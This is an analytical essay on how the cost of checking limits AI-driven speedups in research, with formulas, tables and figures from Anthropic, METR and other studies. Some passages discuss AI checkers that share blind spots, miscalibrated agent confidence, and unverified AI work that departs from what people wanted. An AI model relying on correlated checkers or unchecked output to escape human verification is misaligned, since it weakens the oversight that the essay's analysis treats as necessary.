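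Good tools ensure that the verdict on an artefact, such as a formal proof, is correct. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But no tool ensures that the artefact matches the original claim. An AI that translates a theorem into Lean may write "prime" where the author wrote "odd", and Lean may accept the result because it is a correct proof of a different theorem.

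The same thing can happen with an optimizer. For example, the claim might be that a new optimizer beats AdamW, but the artefact is a script that compares it with a badly tuned AdamW, and the verdict is p < 0.01. An agent can rerun the script for a few dollars and get the same p-value, but the claim may still be false. The experts who rejected two agent-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues objected mainly to the gap between claim and artefact, which a rerun wouldn't have revealed.

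Eigner and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation matches the original text. This result, by Bastounis and colleagues, concerns the hardest possible cases, like Wentworth's example of programs that halt. It doesn't show that AI usually gets the translation wrong, or that a person would do better on the hard cases. A better reason to keep people involved is that the original text can be ambiguous. If a paper gives the largest value as 0.37, only its author can say whether that number is exact or rounded.

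In their framework, a person therefore makes decisions at four points:

1. Before the tools run, the person states the claims and what would count as confirming them.
2. After the tools run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted any ambiguous claims.
3. After an audit, which an AI can do, the person decides what to do about each mismatch between claim and artefact.
4. At the end, the person confirms the record of which decisions came from the human and which from the AI.

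The audit can make the first gap easier to see. The auditor translates each artefact back into plain language so that a person can compare it with the claim. It also changes one assumption or data item at a time and repeats the check. If the check still passes after a change that should matter, the artefact was not using what was changed.

Each PaperBench rubric defines what it means to reproduce a paper, and took people several weeks to write. Marking an attempt against a finished rubric cost $66. Salunkhe and colleagues reduced the work of defining a reproduction by choosing a single number for each paper. An AI agent proposed the number, and people audited the selected papers.

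### Making papers easier to check

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that most of the effort of checking a paper often goes into validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first impression of novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. To check validity, the reviewer has to find each claim, locate its evidence, work out the unstated assumptions and see whether the argument holds. The author knew how these parts fit together while writing, but ordinary prose leaves much of that out, so every reader has to reconstruct it.

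Ma's remedy is a "blueprint", a diagram published with the paper that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. If 50 readers each spend two hours reconstructing an argument, they spend 100 hours in total. If the author spends 10 hours on a blueprint, G rises a little, but each reader then needs only half an hour, so V falls a lot and the total drops to 35 hours.

Ma argues that better AI would not be enough by itself. Paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable models even if better ones exist. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to examine them one at a time. The second argument is weak for reruns, since agents can rerun many papers at once for a few dollars each. The first is stronger because different people pay for producing and checking papers. At $9 each, someone can produce 1,000 papers for $9,000, but a journal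 that spent $29 rerunning each one would pay $29,000.

Tom Cunningham is more optimistic. In *LLM verification*, he predicts that documents will come with a checklist of properties that AI models have verified, and recommends asking a model for both an answer and a way to check it. He also argues that AI generation and AI checking make each other more valuable. He models this as a search through ideas of unknown value, in which the searcher pays a fixed cost to learn each idea's value.

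For example, suppose each idea is worth between $0 and $1,000, with every value equally likely. The searcher checks ideas one at a time and stops when another check is no longer worth its price. The average profit is then:

| | One idea | Ten ideas |
|---|---|---|
| A check costs $125 | $375 | $500 |
| A check costs $5 | $495 | $871 |

More ideas alone add $125, and cheaper checks alone add $120. Together they add $496, about twice the sum of the separate gains. When checks are expensive, the searcher can't afford to check most of the ten ideas. In the model, checks are always right, but an AI checker is sometimes wrong.

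### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker built like the producer may share its blind spots. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their mistakes coincide completely, the second checker adds nothing and 20% of errors still get through. In between, with a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, the share that both miss is

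0.04 + 0.16ρ

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between two AI judges' errors, so nine judges gave only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges gave as much information as 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

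The table applies these figures to 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong. It assumes that both checkers pass every right candidate:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36 | 26% |
| 0.21 | 7.4% | 66 | 40% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 92 | 48% |
| 1 | 20% | 180 | 64% |

At the measured correlations, a second checker catches about half to two thirds of the errors that the first one missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent. Each additional checker helps less, and with a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. These studies used short items with known answers, so the correlation could be quite different for research papers. A 20% miss rate may also be optimistic for subtle errors, since Anthropic's automated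 code reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

A model that checks another model's work can also miss mistakes that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it would also have made. More accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, so the higher correlation between them doesn't mean that more errors get through.

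A different model usually checks work better than the model that produced it. *PROVE* (2026) measured how well checkers separated right answers from wrong ones on questions about medical images, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking by a different model scored 0.821, and self-checking scored 0.726.

Even so, a second review by the same model can find new problems. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so about half of all the problems they reported appeared in both. At that rate, if each review reports 100 problems, they share about 69, and the second adds about 31 new ones. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can catch its own errors because a checker can concentrate on one claim, compare attempts that disagree, and look up or recompute a specific fact. An error can survive if no attempt questions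 the claim or the available evidence can't settle it.

Combining the checkers' answers by majority vote discards some correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in a benchmark of Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Voting helped in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), where agents wrote many versions of the same program. The versions shared a few recurring kinds of bug, but a vote among three was still more reliable on average than a single version.

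For research, it makes more sense to treat a single objection as a reason to look further, because confirming a specific flaw often takes little work. An experiment is better still when it can settle the question. Two models can both wrongly predict that a setting speeds up training, and measuring the loss would reveal the error.

### Compute and confidence in the checker

Cheaper AI models don't lower the compute cost of a rerun. Salunkhe and colleagues limited this cost by choosing the cheapest experiment that still supported each paper's central claim, up to 96 H100-hours, or $192 at their rate of $2 an hour. This works only if the small experiment does support the claim.

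People also need a reason to trust the checker. Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to audit each agent's logs and outputs, and had people grade 396 of the 400 runs. Measured against the human grades, the auditor had an F1 score of 0.82 for deciding whether an agent had reproduced the result. If it wrongly passed as many runs as it wrongly failed, the human graders would have failed about 13 of the 73 runs it marked as reproduced.

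An agent's stated confidence doesn't help a person much in deciding which of its results to recheck. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, agents were right 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

One alternative is to recheck a random sample of the AI checker's verdicts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found in simulations that random audits by a perfect checker cost little but remove few errors, while panels of AI checkers cost much more and remove many more errors. However, random audits show how often the AI checker is wrong, which a panel can't do if its members miss the same errors.

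To show with 95% confidence that an AI checker misses fewer than 5% of errors, a person has to test it on 59 papers with known errors, and it has to catch all of them. If an expert needs two days to establish the error in each paper, at $1,600 per paper, the test costs $94,400. That adds about $9 to the cost of each check if the model checks 10,000 papers, but $944 if it checks only 100. Planting errors in sound papers would be much cheaper, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Each new model also needs its own test, because it may miss different errors.

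## How the spread of ratios sets the overall speedup

The checking ratio, r, varies more than a thousandfold across the six kinds of research output. It also depends on whether the cost is measured in computing or human attention, and on whether a person or an AI agent produces the candidate.

| Kind of work | Check | r in computing (including AI models) | r in human time, produced by a person / an agent | How a wrong result gets through |
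|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster GPU kernel | Compare outputs with a trusted version and time both | 0.03 to 0.37 (measured) | 0.06 / 1 (estimate) | Tests miss an array shape, or the timer misses some of the work |
| Code covered by tests | Run the tests, then review the code | 0.13 (estimate) | 0.4 / 3 (estimate) | No test covers the fault |
| Better training setting | Train with both settings on many seeds | 2 to 9 (measured), 32 or more for small gains (estimate) | 0.03 / 1 (estimate) | Lucky seed, best of many tries or weak baseline |
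| Ablation | Read the logs, then rerun and retune some versions | 0.33 to 10 (estimate) | 0.1 / 2 (estimate) | Badly tuned reduced versions or overlapping components |
| New method | Tune the rivals, then test other tasks and larger models | About 32 (estimate) | 0.05 / 24 (estimate) | Badly tuned rivals, or a gain that disappears at scale |
| Paper on an open question | Rerun the code, and have an expert judge the argument and its novelty | Under 0.01 for the rerun (estimate) | 0.03 / 16 (estimate) | Real numbers that don't support the conclusion |

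The two measured entries come from METR's records of what its agents spent. Each is the cost of running kernels or training models divided by the cost of the language model. The computing estimates use the prices in the earlier examples.

In the human-time column, a person needs 8 hours to produce a kernel, 1.3 for a code change, 16 for a setting or an ablation, and 500 for a new method or a paper. Instructing an agent takes 10 minutes for a code change, half an hour for a kernel or a setting, and an hour for an ablation, a new method or a paper. Checking takes the same time whether a person or an agent produced the candidate. It takes about half an hour for a kernel, a code change or a setting, two hours for an ablation, two working days for a paper, and three for a new method.

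Measurements from other fields also show r rising as generation gets cheaper. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, an article by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents to write and 17.9 cents for an AI agent to fact-check, so r was 13. Two cheaper models wrote articles for about 0.1 cents each, but checking one still cost over 20 cents, so r was above 100. On average, web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost, and a cheaper language model would not reduce that part.

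### The speedup for one kind of work

Suppose that producing a candidate took one unit of time before AI. Checking it took r units, so the whole job took 1 + r. If AI makes generation a times faster and checking b times faster, the job now takes 1/a + r/b. The speedup, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

S = (1 + r) / (1/a + r/b)

When a person writes a code change and a colleague reviews it, r, the ratio of review time to writing time, is about 0.4. If an agent writes the code ten times faster and the review takes as long as before, the overall speedup S is 1.4/0.5, or 2.8.

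If generation takes no time and checking doesn't change, 1/a falls to zero and b is 1. The speedup is then (1 + r)/r, or 1 + 1/r, which is the most that improving generation alone can achieve.

| r before AI | Generation 10 times faster | Generation 100 times faster | Free generation (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.5x | 34x | 51x |
| 0.25 | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 1 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
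| 4 | 1.22x | 1.247x | 1.25x |

Going from 10 to 100 times faster generation quadruples the speedup when r is 0.02 and adds about 2% when r is 4.

In the formula, r is the ratio before AI, measured in whatever resource is scarce. The ratio after an agent has taken over the work shows how much speedup is left. An agent's code change with a 30-minute review has a ratio of about 3, so even if writing the instructions took no time, the job would only get another 1.3 times faster.

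The formula also assumes that p, the share of candidates that are right, stays the same. The time per accepted result is (G + V)/p, so the speedup changes in proportion to p. For a paper that takes 500 hours to write and 16 to review, the speedup can be at most about 32x. But if half of the human-written papers hold up and only one in 50 of the agent's does, that maximum falls to 1.3x. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the experts rejected both of the agents' papers. If that were the agents' usual success rate, there would be no speedup.

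In a research field, each reader repeats the check, as Ma points out. The 50 readers in the earlier example spend 100 hours in total, so if the paper took 500 hours to write, r for the field is 0.2 and the ceiling on the speedup is 6x.

### Four kinds of work together

A research project usually needs several kinds of work with different ratios. Suppose a team divides its time equally between four kinds, with r equal to 0.02, 0.25, 1 and 4. These values are only illustrative, but 0.02 is close to the ratio for human-written code that needs no checking beyond its tests, and 4 is within METR's range for training settings. If generation took no time and checking took as long as before, the four speedups would be 51x, 5x, 2x and 1.25x.

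The simplest case is a project that needs all four kinds of work in fixed proportion. If the project took four hours before AI, one for each kind, the same work now takes about 1, 12, 30 and 48 minutes, or 91 minutes in total. The overall speedup is 2.6x, and more than half of the remaining time is the 48 minutes spent on the kind with an r of 4.

A team that can choose its projects may do better by moving time to the work that AI has sped up most. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. When one kind becomes 1% faster relative to another, the team does about σ% more of it relative to the other. If s is the share of time that each kind took before AI, and S is its speedup, then

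total speedup = (sum of s × S^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

where the sum runs over all kinds of work. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), METR's Tom Cunningham gives the version for two kinds of work, one of which AI speeds up. At σ = 0 the formula gives the fixed-proportion result. At σ = 1 it would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the total approaches the product of all the S^s terms. At σ = 2 it is the average of the four speedups.

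| σ | Total speedup | Time spent afterwards on the r = 0.02 kind | Time spent afterwards on the r = 4 kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 2.6x | 1% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 3.3x | 6% | 41% |
| 1 | 5.0x | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 14.8x | 86% | 2% |

The elasticity matters so much because it determines where the saved time goes. If the team needs every kind of output in fixed proportion, the time it saves on kernels and scripts goes into the slow checks that each project still needs. If the kinds replace each other easily, the team spends most of its time on output that is quick to check and largely gives up output that is slow to check. At σ = 2, it produces about 176 times as much of the r = 0.02 kind as before and only about a tenth as much of the r = 4 kind.

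The time shares have to be measured before people adopt AI. Cunningham gives the example of a 5x speedup on tasks that take 10% of a person's time. If the 10% is the share before AI, total output rises by 8.7% at σ = 0 and by 40% at σ = 2. If it is the share afterwards, output rises by 40% at σ = 0 and by 8.7% at σ = 2. Anyone who measures time shares only after people have adopted AI therefore also needs to know how those people's work has changed.

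### Faster checking

When generation takes no time, all the remaining time is spent on checking, so if AI makes every check b times faster, the total speedup also grows by a factor of b. In the fixed-proportion example, doubling the speed of checking raises the total speedup from 2.6x to 5.3x, and tripling it gives 7.9x. The same rule holds for any σ, as long as every kind of check speeds up equally.

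The multiplication is exact only when generation takes no time, but faster checking matters well before that. If generation is ten times faster, the overall speedup at fixed proportions is 2.3x. Making generation another ten times faster raises it to 2.6x, while doubling the speed of checking instead raises it to 4.0x.

In a randomized experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, reproducing a published result took 2.1 times as long without an agent as with one, which gives a rough value of b for one kind of check. If every check sped up that much and generation took no time, the fixed-proportion total would be about 5.5x. But a rerun is one of the easiest checks to hand to an agent, so b is probably much lower for judging whether an argument is sound.

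Checking by AI also costs money. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model check every step of a coding agent's work made the run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked run, partly because the agent had to generate several candidates for each step. Checks can recover some of the cost by keeping the agent from pursuing wrong approaches. If an agent checks 15% of its own steps, the run has to become 22% shorter to break even, but the largest reductions observed were 17% and 19%. If a small local model with no usage fee does the checking, a 10% reduction is enough.

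The elasticity σ also determines which checks are most worth speeding up. If the kinds of work stay in fixed proportions, making the r = 4 checks twice as fast raises the total speedup from 2.6x to 3.6x, while doing the same for the r = 0.02 checks barely changes it. At σ = 2, making the r = 0.02 checks twice as fast raises the total from 14.8x to 27.6x, while doing the same for the r = 4 checks raises it only to 15.1x. A laboratory that plans to build an AI checker therefore has to decide first whether it could do without the work with high r.

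### Estimates of the elasticity

Nobody has measured σ between kinds of research with different checking ratios, but related quantities have been estimated. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a value of 0.5 for tasks across the US economy. They cite studies that mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour at around 0.5, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher. They also note that the share of US income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

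Jones and Tonetti call tasks with an elasticity below 1 "weak links", because unlimited output of some tasks still gives limited output overall. If three of the four kinds of work in the example took no time and AI didn't help with the fourth, the total speedup would be 4x at σ = 0 and 16x at σ = 0.5.

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, applies the same idea to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper uses an elasticity of 0.61 and assumes that AI can do a share α of research tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, the remaining tasks limit research output to (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human researchers could produce alone. At σ = 0.61, the limit is about 6x when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370x when it can do 90%. If the tasks had to be done in fixed proportion, the limits would be 2x and 10x.

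This model divides tasks into those AI can do and those it can't, and doesn't count the work of checking separately. If AI can write a paper but an expert needs two days to review it, the task belongs partly in each group. Counting it as fully automated would overstate the maximum overall speedup.

METR's Thomas Kwa infers a minimum value of σ from the growth in Anthropic's code output per person, which reached about eight times its 2021–2024 level. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI and needed code and other work in fixed proportion. Even instant coding could then only double code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work. At σ = 0.5, producing eight times as much code would require coding to be 23 times faster and take 17% of researchers' time. Kwa thinks the true speedup is smaller and the true share larger, so σ is at least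 0.5.

AI-written code can be longer than human code for the same job, which weakens the inference. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. But even if half of Anthropic's new lines were padding, the remaining fourfold increase would rule out fixed proportions under Kwa's assumptions. The estimate concerns coding and everything else a researcher does, so it is only indirect evidence about swapping one research question for another.

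An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems the most reasonable assumption, which would put the overall speedup in the example between 3.3x and 5.0x. The elasticity probably depends on the time frame. A team halfway through a project needs a particular ablation and can't replace it with ten faster kernels, but over several years a laboratory can choose projects that avoid expensive ablations.

### Whether checking caps the gain

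Economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu take the most pessimistic view of checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that AI will produce ever more work but that the value people get from it "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Their model treats a task as safe to automate if AI can do it for less than a person's wage and checking the result costs less than a budget, B, the most anyone would pay for the check. They expect people to use work unchecked if it meets only the first condition.

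The cost of checking in the model is

wage × time until the outcome is known / experience of the checker

Suppose a checker of average experience earns $100 an hour. Checking for a mistake that shows up after six minutes costs $10, and checking a strategy whose result is known after 1,000 working hours costs $100,000. A checker with ten times the experience who works ten times as fast for the same wage could check the strategy for $10,000. Experienced people usually earn more, though. If someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times the wage, their check costs twice as much as the average checker's.

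Counting the whole wait as the checker's time makes sense if the checker is responsible for the outcome throughout, which is the reason Catalini and colleagues give. It makes less sense for a three-week training run, because the researcher can do other work in the meantime. The formula therefore overstates how much human time slow checks take in much of machine learning.

The cap in Catalini and colleagues' model arises because only verified machine work counts as productive, and they expect the verified share to shrink as machine work grows. If machine work increases tenfold and people can check only as much as before, the verified share falls to a tenth of what it was and output stays the same. The cap doesn't come from the elasticity of substitution between work that computers can measure and work that needs human judgement, which the model sets at 1. At that elasticity, if the two have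 equal weight, 100 times as much measurable work gives 10 times the output, and output keeps growing without limit.

The argument is therefore strongest where people do the checking. The paper counts checks that a computer can run, such as unit tests, as ordinary execution that AI can take over. That includes most of the work of checking a kernel, but not judging whether a paper's argument is sound or deciding which rival methods a new one has to beat.

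Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of good checkers may shrink, because people learn to check work by doing it and AI is taking over the routine tasks that beginners used to learn on. The paper cites a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In the model, if people do half as much routine work and nothing replaces the practice, their experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. This makes b 0.5, which would cut the fixed-proportion total from 2.6x to 1.3x. As a remedy, the paper proposes deliberate practice on simulated tasks, which could use AI.

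The opposing view is that research will shift towards work that is easy to check. This has already happened to some extent in the wider economy, where, according to Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, people have so far adopted AI mainly for work they can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code. A laboratory could similarly replace some large training runs with many small experiments.

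Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks relatively little of AI companies' current work can be both done without new ideas and checked with few resources. His examples of work that qualifies include writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a benchmark that takes little compute to run. Optimizing a full-scale training run doesn't qualify, because confirming that it still works takes experiments that use a lot of compute. He therefore expects very strong performance on the qualifying tasks to give a moderate speedup, after which companies would quickly run into other limits.

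However, Greenblatt also considers an extreme case in which AI does all cheap-to-check work a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than today at anything else. He thinks AI research would then speed up massively, probably by very different methods from today's, such as running enormous numbers of small experiments. This implies that σ is above 1 when the price difference is large enough. At σ = 0.5, a trillionfold speedup on a quarter of the work would speed up the total by less than 1.8x.

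Both views can be right about different parts of research. Small experiments can replace large ones in the search for ideas, but a company about to spend $100 million on a training run still has to know whether an idea works at that scale. Checking limits the speedup most at this last step, which a laboratory can't skip by choosing easier questions.

### The falling value of extra cheap work

A constant elasticity gives poor estimates when costs change by a very large factor. At σ = 2, the formula holds only if 176 times as much of the cheap kind of work is still useful, but only a limited number of kernels take up much of a laboratory's computing. Once those are fast, optimizing the next thousand saves very little.

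METR (2026) calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it cheap a "Cadillac task", and gives three ways to measure the gain from AI when people change what they do:

- The gain on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI.
- The gain in value is how much more their work is worth.
- The gain on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would have taken without AI.

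If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the speedup on the tasks they did before AI and the speedup on the tasks they do with it. In METR's example, an engineer divides the day equally between documents and code changes, and AI makes the code changes five times faster. The gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

The range is much wider for the four kinds of research. At σ = 2, the gain is 2.6x on old tasks, 14.8x in value and 44x on new tasks. A team could therefore truthfully report that its work would have taken 44 times as long without AI, even though the value of its work had increased by a factor of only 14.8.

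Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the gain in value can be far smaller than the time saved suggests. They measure the gain as the area under a demand curve, which shows how much of a task people would do depending on how long it takes. One of them started building personal apps when a model could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would previously have taken him months, so the time saved looks enormous. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were worth little to him compared with the time they would have taken.

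Unread ablations and dashboards are probably the research equivalent. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa also gives a rough minimum for the value of such work. If a sensible researcher chooses to do a task that AI makes 25 times faster, each hour the task would have taken by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of the researcher's ordinary work.

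### When checks need scarce computing

The speedup formula counts only the time that checking takes, but a training run also uses GPUs that other experiments need. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPU-hours a week for experiments, and a proper comparison of two settings takes 500. It can check 20 ideas a week, even if its researchers have 2,000. If 5% of the ideas are good, it finds one a week on average.

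Better AI can still help by choosing which ideas to test. If a model raises the share of good ideas among those tested from 5% to 10%, the laboratory finds two good ideas a week instead of one with the same GPUs. Greenblatt thinks AI could speed up research massively if it used expensive experiments more efficiently than people do. But he says this would take research judgement at least as good as the top human experts', which he considered at least several years away at the rate of progress he saw in early 2026.

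Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing and human or AI labour, which measures how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In one version of their model, the two are substitutes. In a version that accounts for the size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, in which case unlimited free researchers would barely speed up a laboratory whose GPUs were already busy.

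*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists experimental computing, human labour and data among the inputs that could stop AI from speeding up its own development. Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not experimental computing. Its simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases, and a shortage of GPUs for checks would probably lower that figure.

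### Undetected errors

The formulas treat every accepted result as right. In practice, some wrong results pass, and any one of them can ruin a project that combines several results. Suppose a project needs one result of each of the four kinds and 90% of accepted results are right. All four are then right only 66% of the time. If one wrong result ruins the project and nobody notices until the end, the fixed-proportion speedup falls from 2.6x to 1.7x, assuming that errors were negligible before AI.

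Skipping a check makes this harder to notice because it raises the measured speedup. If generation is free and nothing is checked, the formula gives an unlimited speedup for any kind of work. Catalini and colleagues estimate the resulting harm by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share nobody has verified and the share that departs from what people wanted. For example, if AI does 1,000 hours of work, of which 40% is unverified and 10% departs from what people wanted, 40 hours of faulty work enter use. If the amount of AI work grows tenfold and people can still verify only 600 hours, the unverified share rises to 94% and the faulty work to 940 hours.

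## What figures from AI companies show

The speedup formula needs data that only AI companies have, and some have started to publish it. Their figures range from eight times as much code per engineer to no significant speedup, partly because they measure different things.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its main figures in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level.

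Neither the 80% figure nor the 8x figure measures research output. The 80% figure shows only who wrote the code, and an engineer who describes a change to Claude and then reviews it may save most of the time the change would have taken, or very little. Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

The company also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

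In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts that the productivity gain was anywhere near 4x. A literal 4x gain means that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but worked four times as fast, in meetings and when thinking as well as when coding. Redwood considers this very unlikely.

Self-estimates are also weak evidence because nobody observes how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for this reason and for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. A new trial would be the proper check, but METR found that it could not run one because developers so strongly preferred working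 with AI.

Two of Anthropic's other figures are more relevant to judgement. The share of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended problems that succeeded without the user having to correct the agent rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Opus 4.5 had a better suggestion than the human 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026.

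Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. In both tests, another copy of Claude judged success, and it may share the blind spots of the model it was judging. The rise over time is better evidence than the level in either test.

### Whether most progress is incremental

Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising dead ends. A natural objection to its figures is that these decisions matter more than everything AI now does. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is very good at.

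The argument is convincing about how much work AI can do, but seeing what breaks is a form of checking, and at large scale it takes a lot of computing. The flaw in the SOAP optimizer, for example, became serious only at 8 billion parameters. An agent could have written the fix in minutes, but somebody still had to train the larger model to discover the problem. Anthropic partly concedes this when it writes that "the doing" now takes almost no human time but still takes compute.

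Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because people could spend most of their time on the small part of the work that sets its direction. The size of this gain depends on how long each decision takes. A researcher who used to spend 5% of the week on these decisions can make at most 20 times as many by doing nothing else. If deciding whether to trust an agent's result takes twice as long as it did for a colleague's, the limit falls to 10 times as many.

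### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

In a note of July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what 8x means for a researcher's whole output. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Before AI, researchers spent half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. Kwa chose one half because it is roughly the median of what people consider reasonable.
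2. AI speeds up coding and nothing else.
3. The elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. Researchers then keep dividing their time equally, so they do as much other work as before and produce eight times as much code. Total output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

The third assumption turns out to matter very little. For each value of σ, Kwa worked out how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, and what that implies for total output:

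| σ | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend little time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast to explain the 8x increase in output. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when output has grown by a factor close to e², or about 7.4, as it has here.

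The first assumption matters much more. The same calculation gives 1.9x if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI and 4.3x if they spent 70%. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary this share, which Anthropic could measure.

Kwa's second version is more relevant to checking. It separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that AI speeds up the high-stakes code by only the cube root of the speedup on the rest. If researchers spent half of their coding time on each before AI, low-stakes code must have become 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. They then produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code, which averages 8x. Total output rises by a factor of 2.49, or between 2.33 and 2.66 across the mixes of low-stakes and high-stakes code that Kwa finds plausible.

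Even 2.8x may be too high for high-stakes code if people check it as carefully as before. In the earlier example, a change to the code for a large training run needed about three hours of tests and reviews. If a person takes 1.3 hours to write such a change, r is 2.3, and even instant writing would make the whole job only 1.4 times as fast. With 1.4x for high-stakes code and the same eightfold total, Kwa's model gives a gain of about 2.0x instead of 2.49x. Those figures also imply that low-stakes coding became about 45 times as fast, which is at the edge of what Kwa considers plausible. The estimate would rise again if AI reviewers shortened the three hours of checking.

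### Padding and low-value code

All these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Kwa discusses several reasons why it may not be, starting with verbosity. The central estimate from METR's 2025 trial is that developers write 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI. Dividing the increase in code by this figure leaves 4.4 times as much code, for which the high-stakes version gives a total gain of only 1.84x to 2.08x.

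Kwa thinks padding explains at most about a factor of two of the growth in code per person, because of when the growth happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters, though newer models don't seem to be much wordier. Kwa acknowledges that people who no longer have time to read code may let it grow longer, which would weaken this argument.

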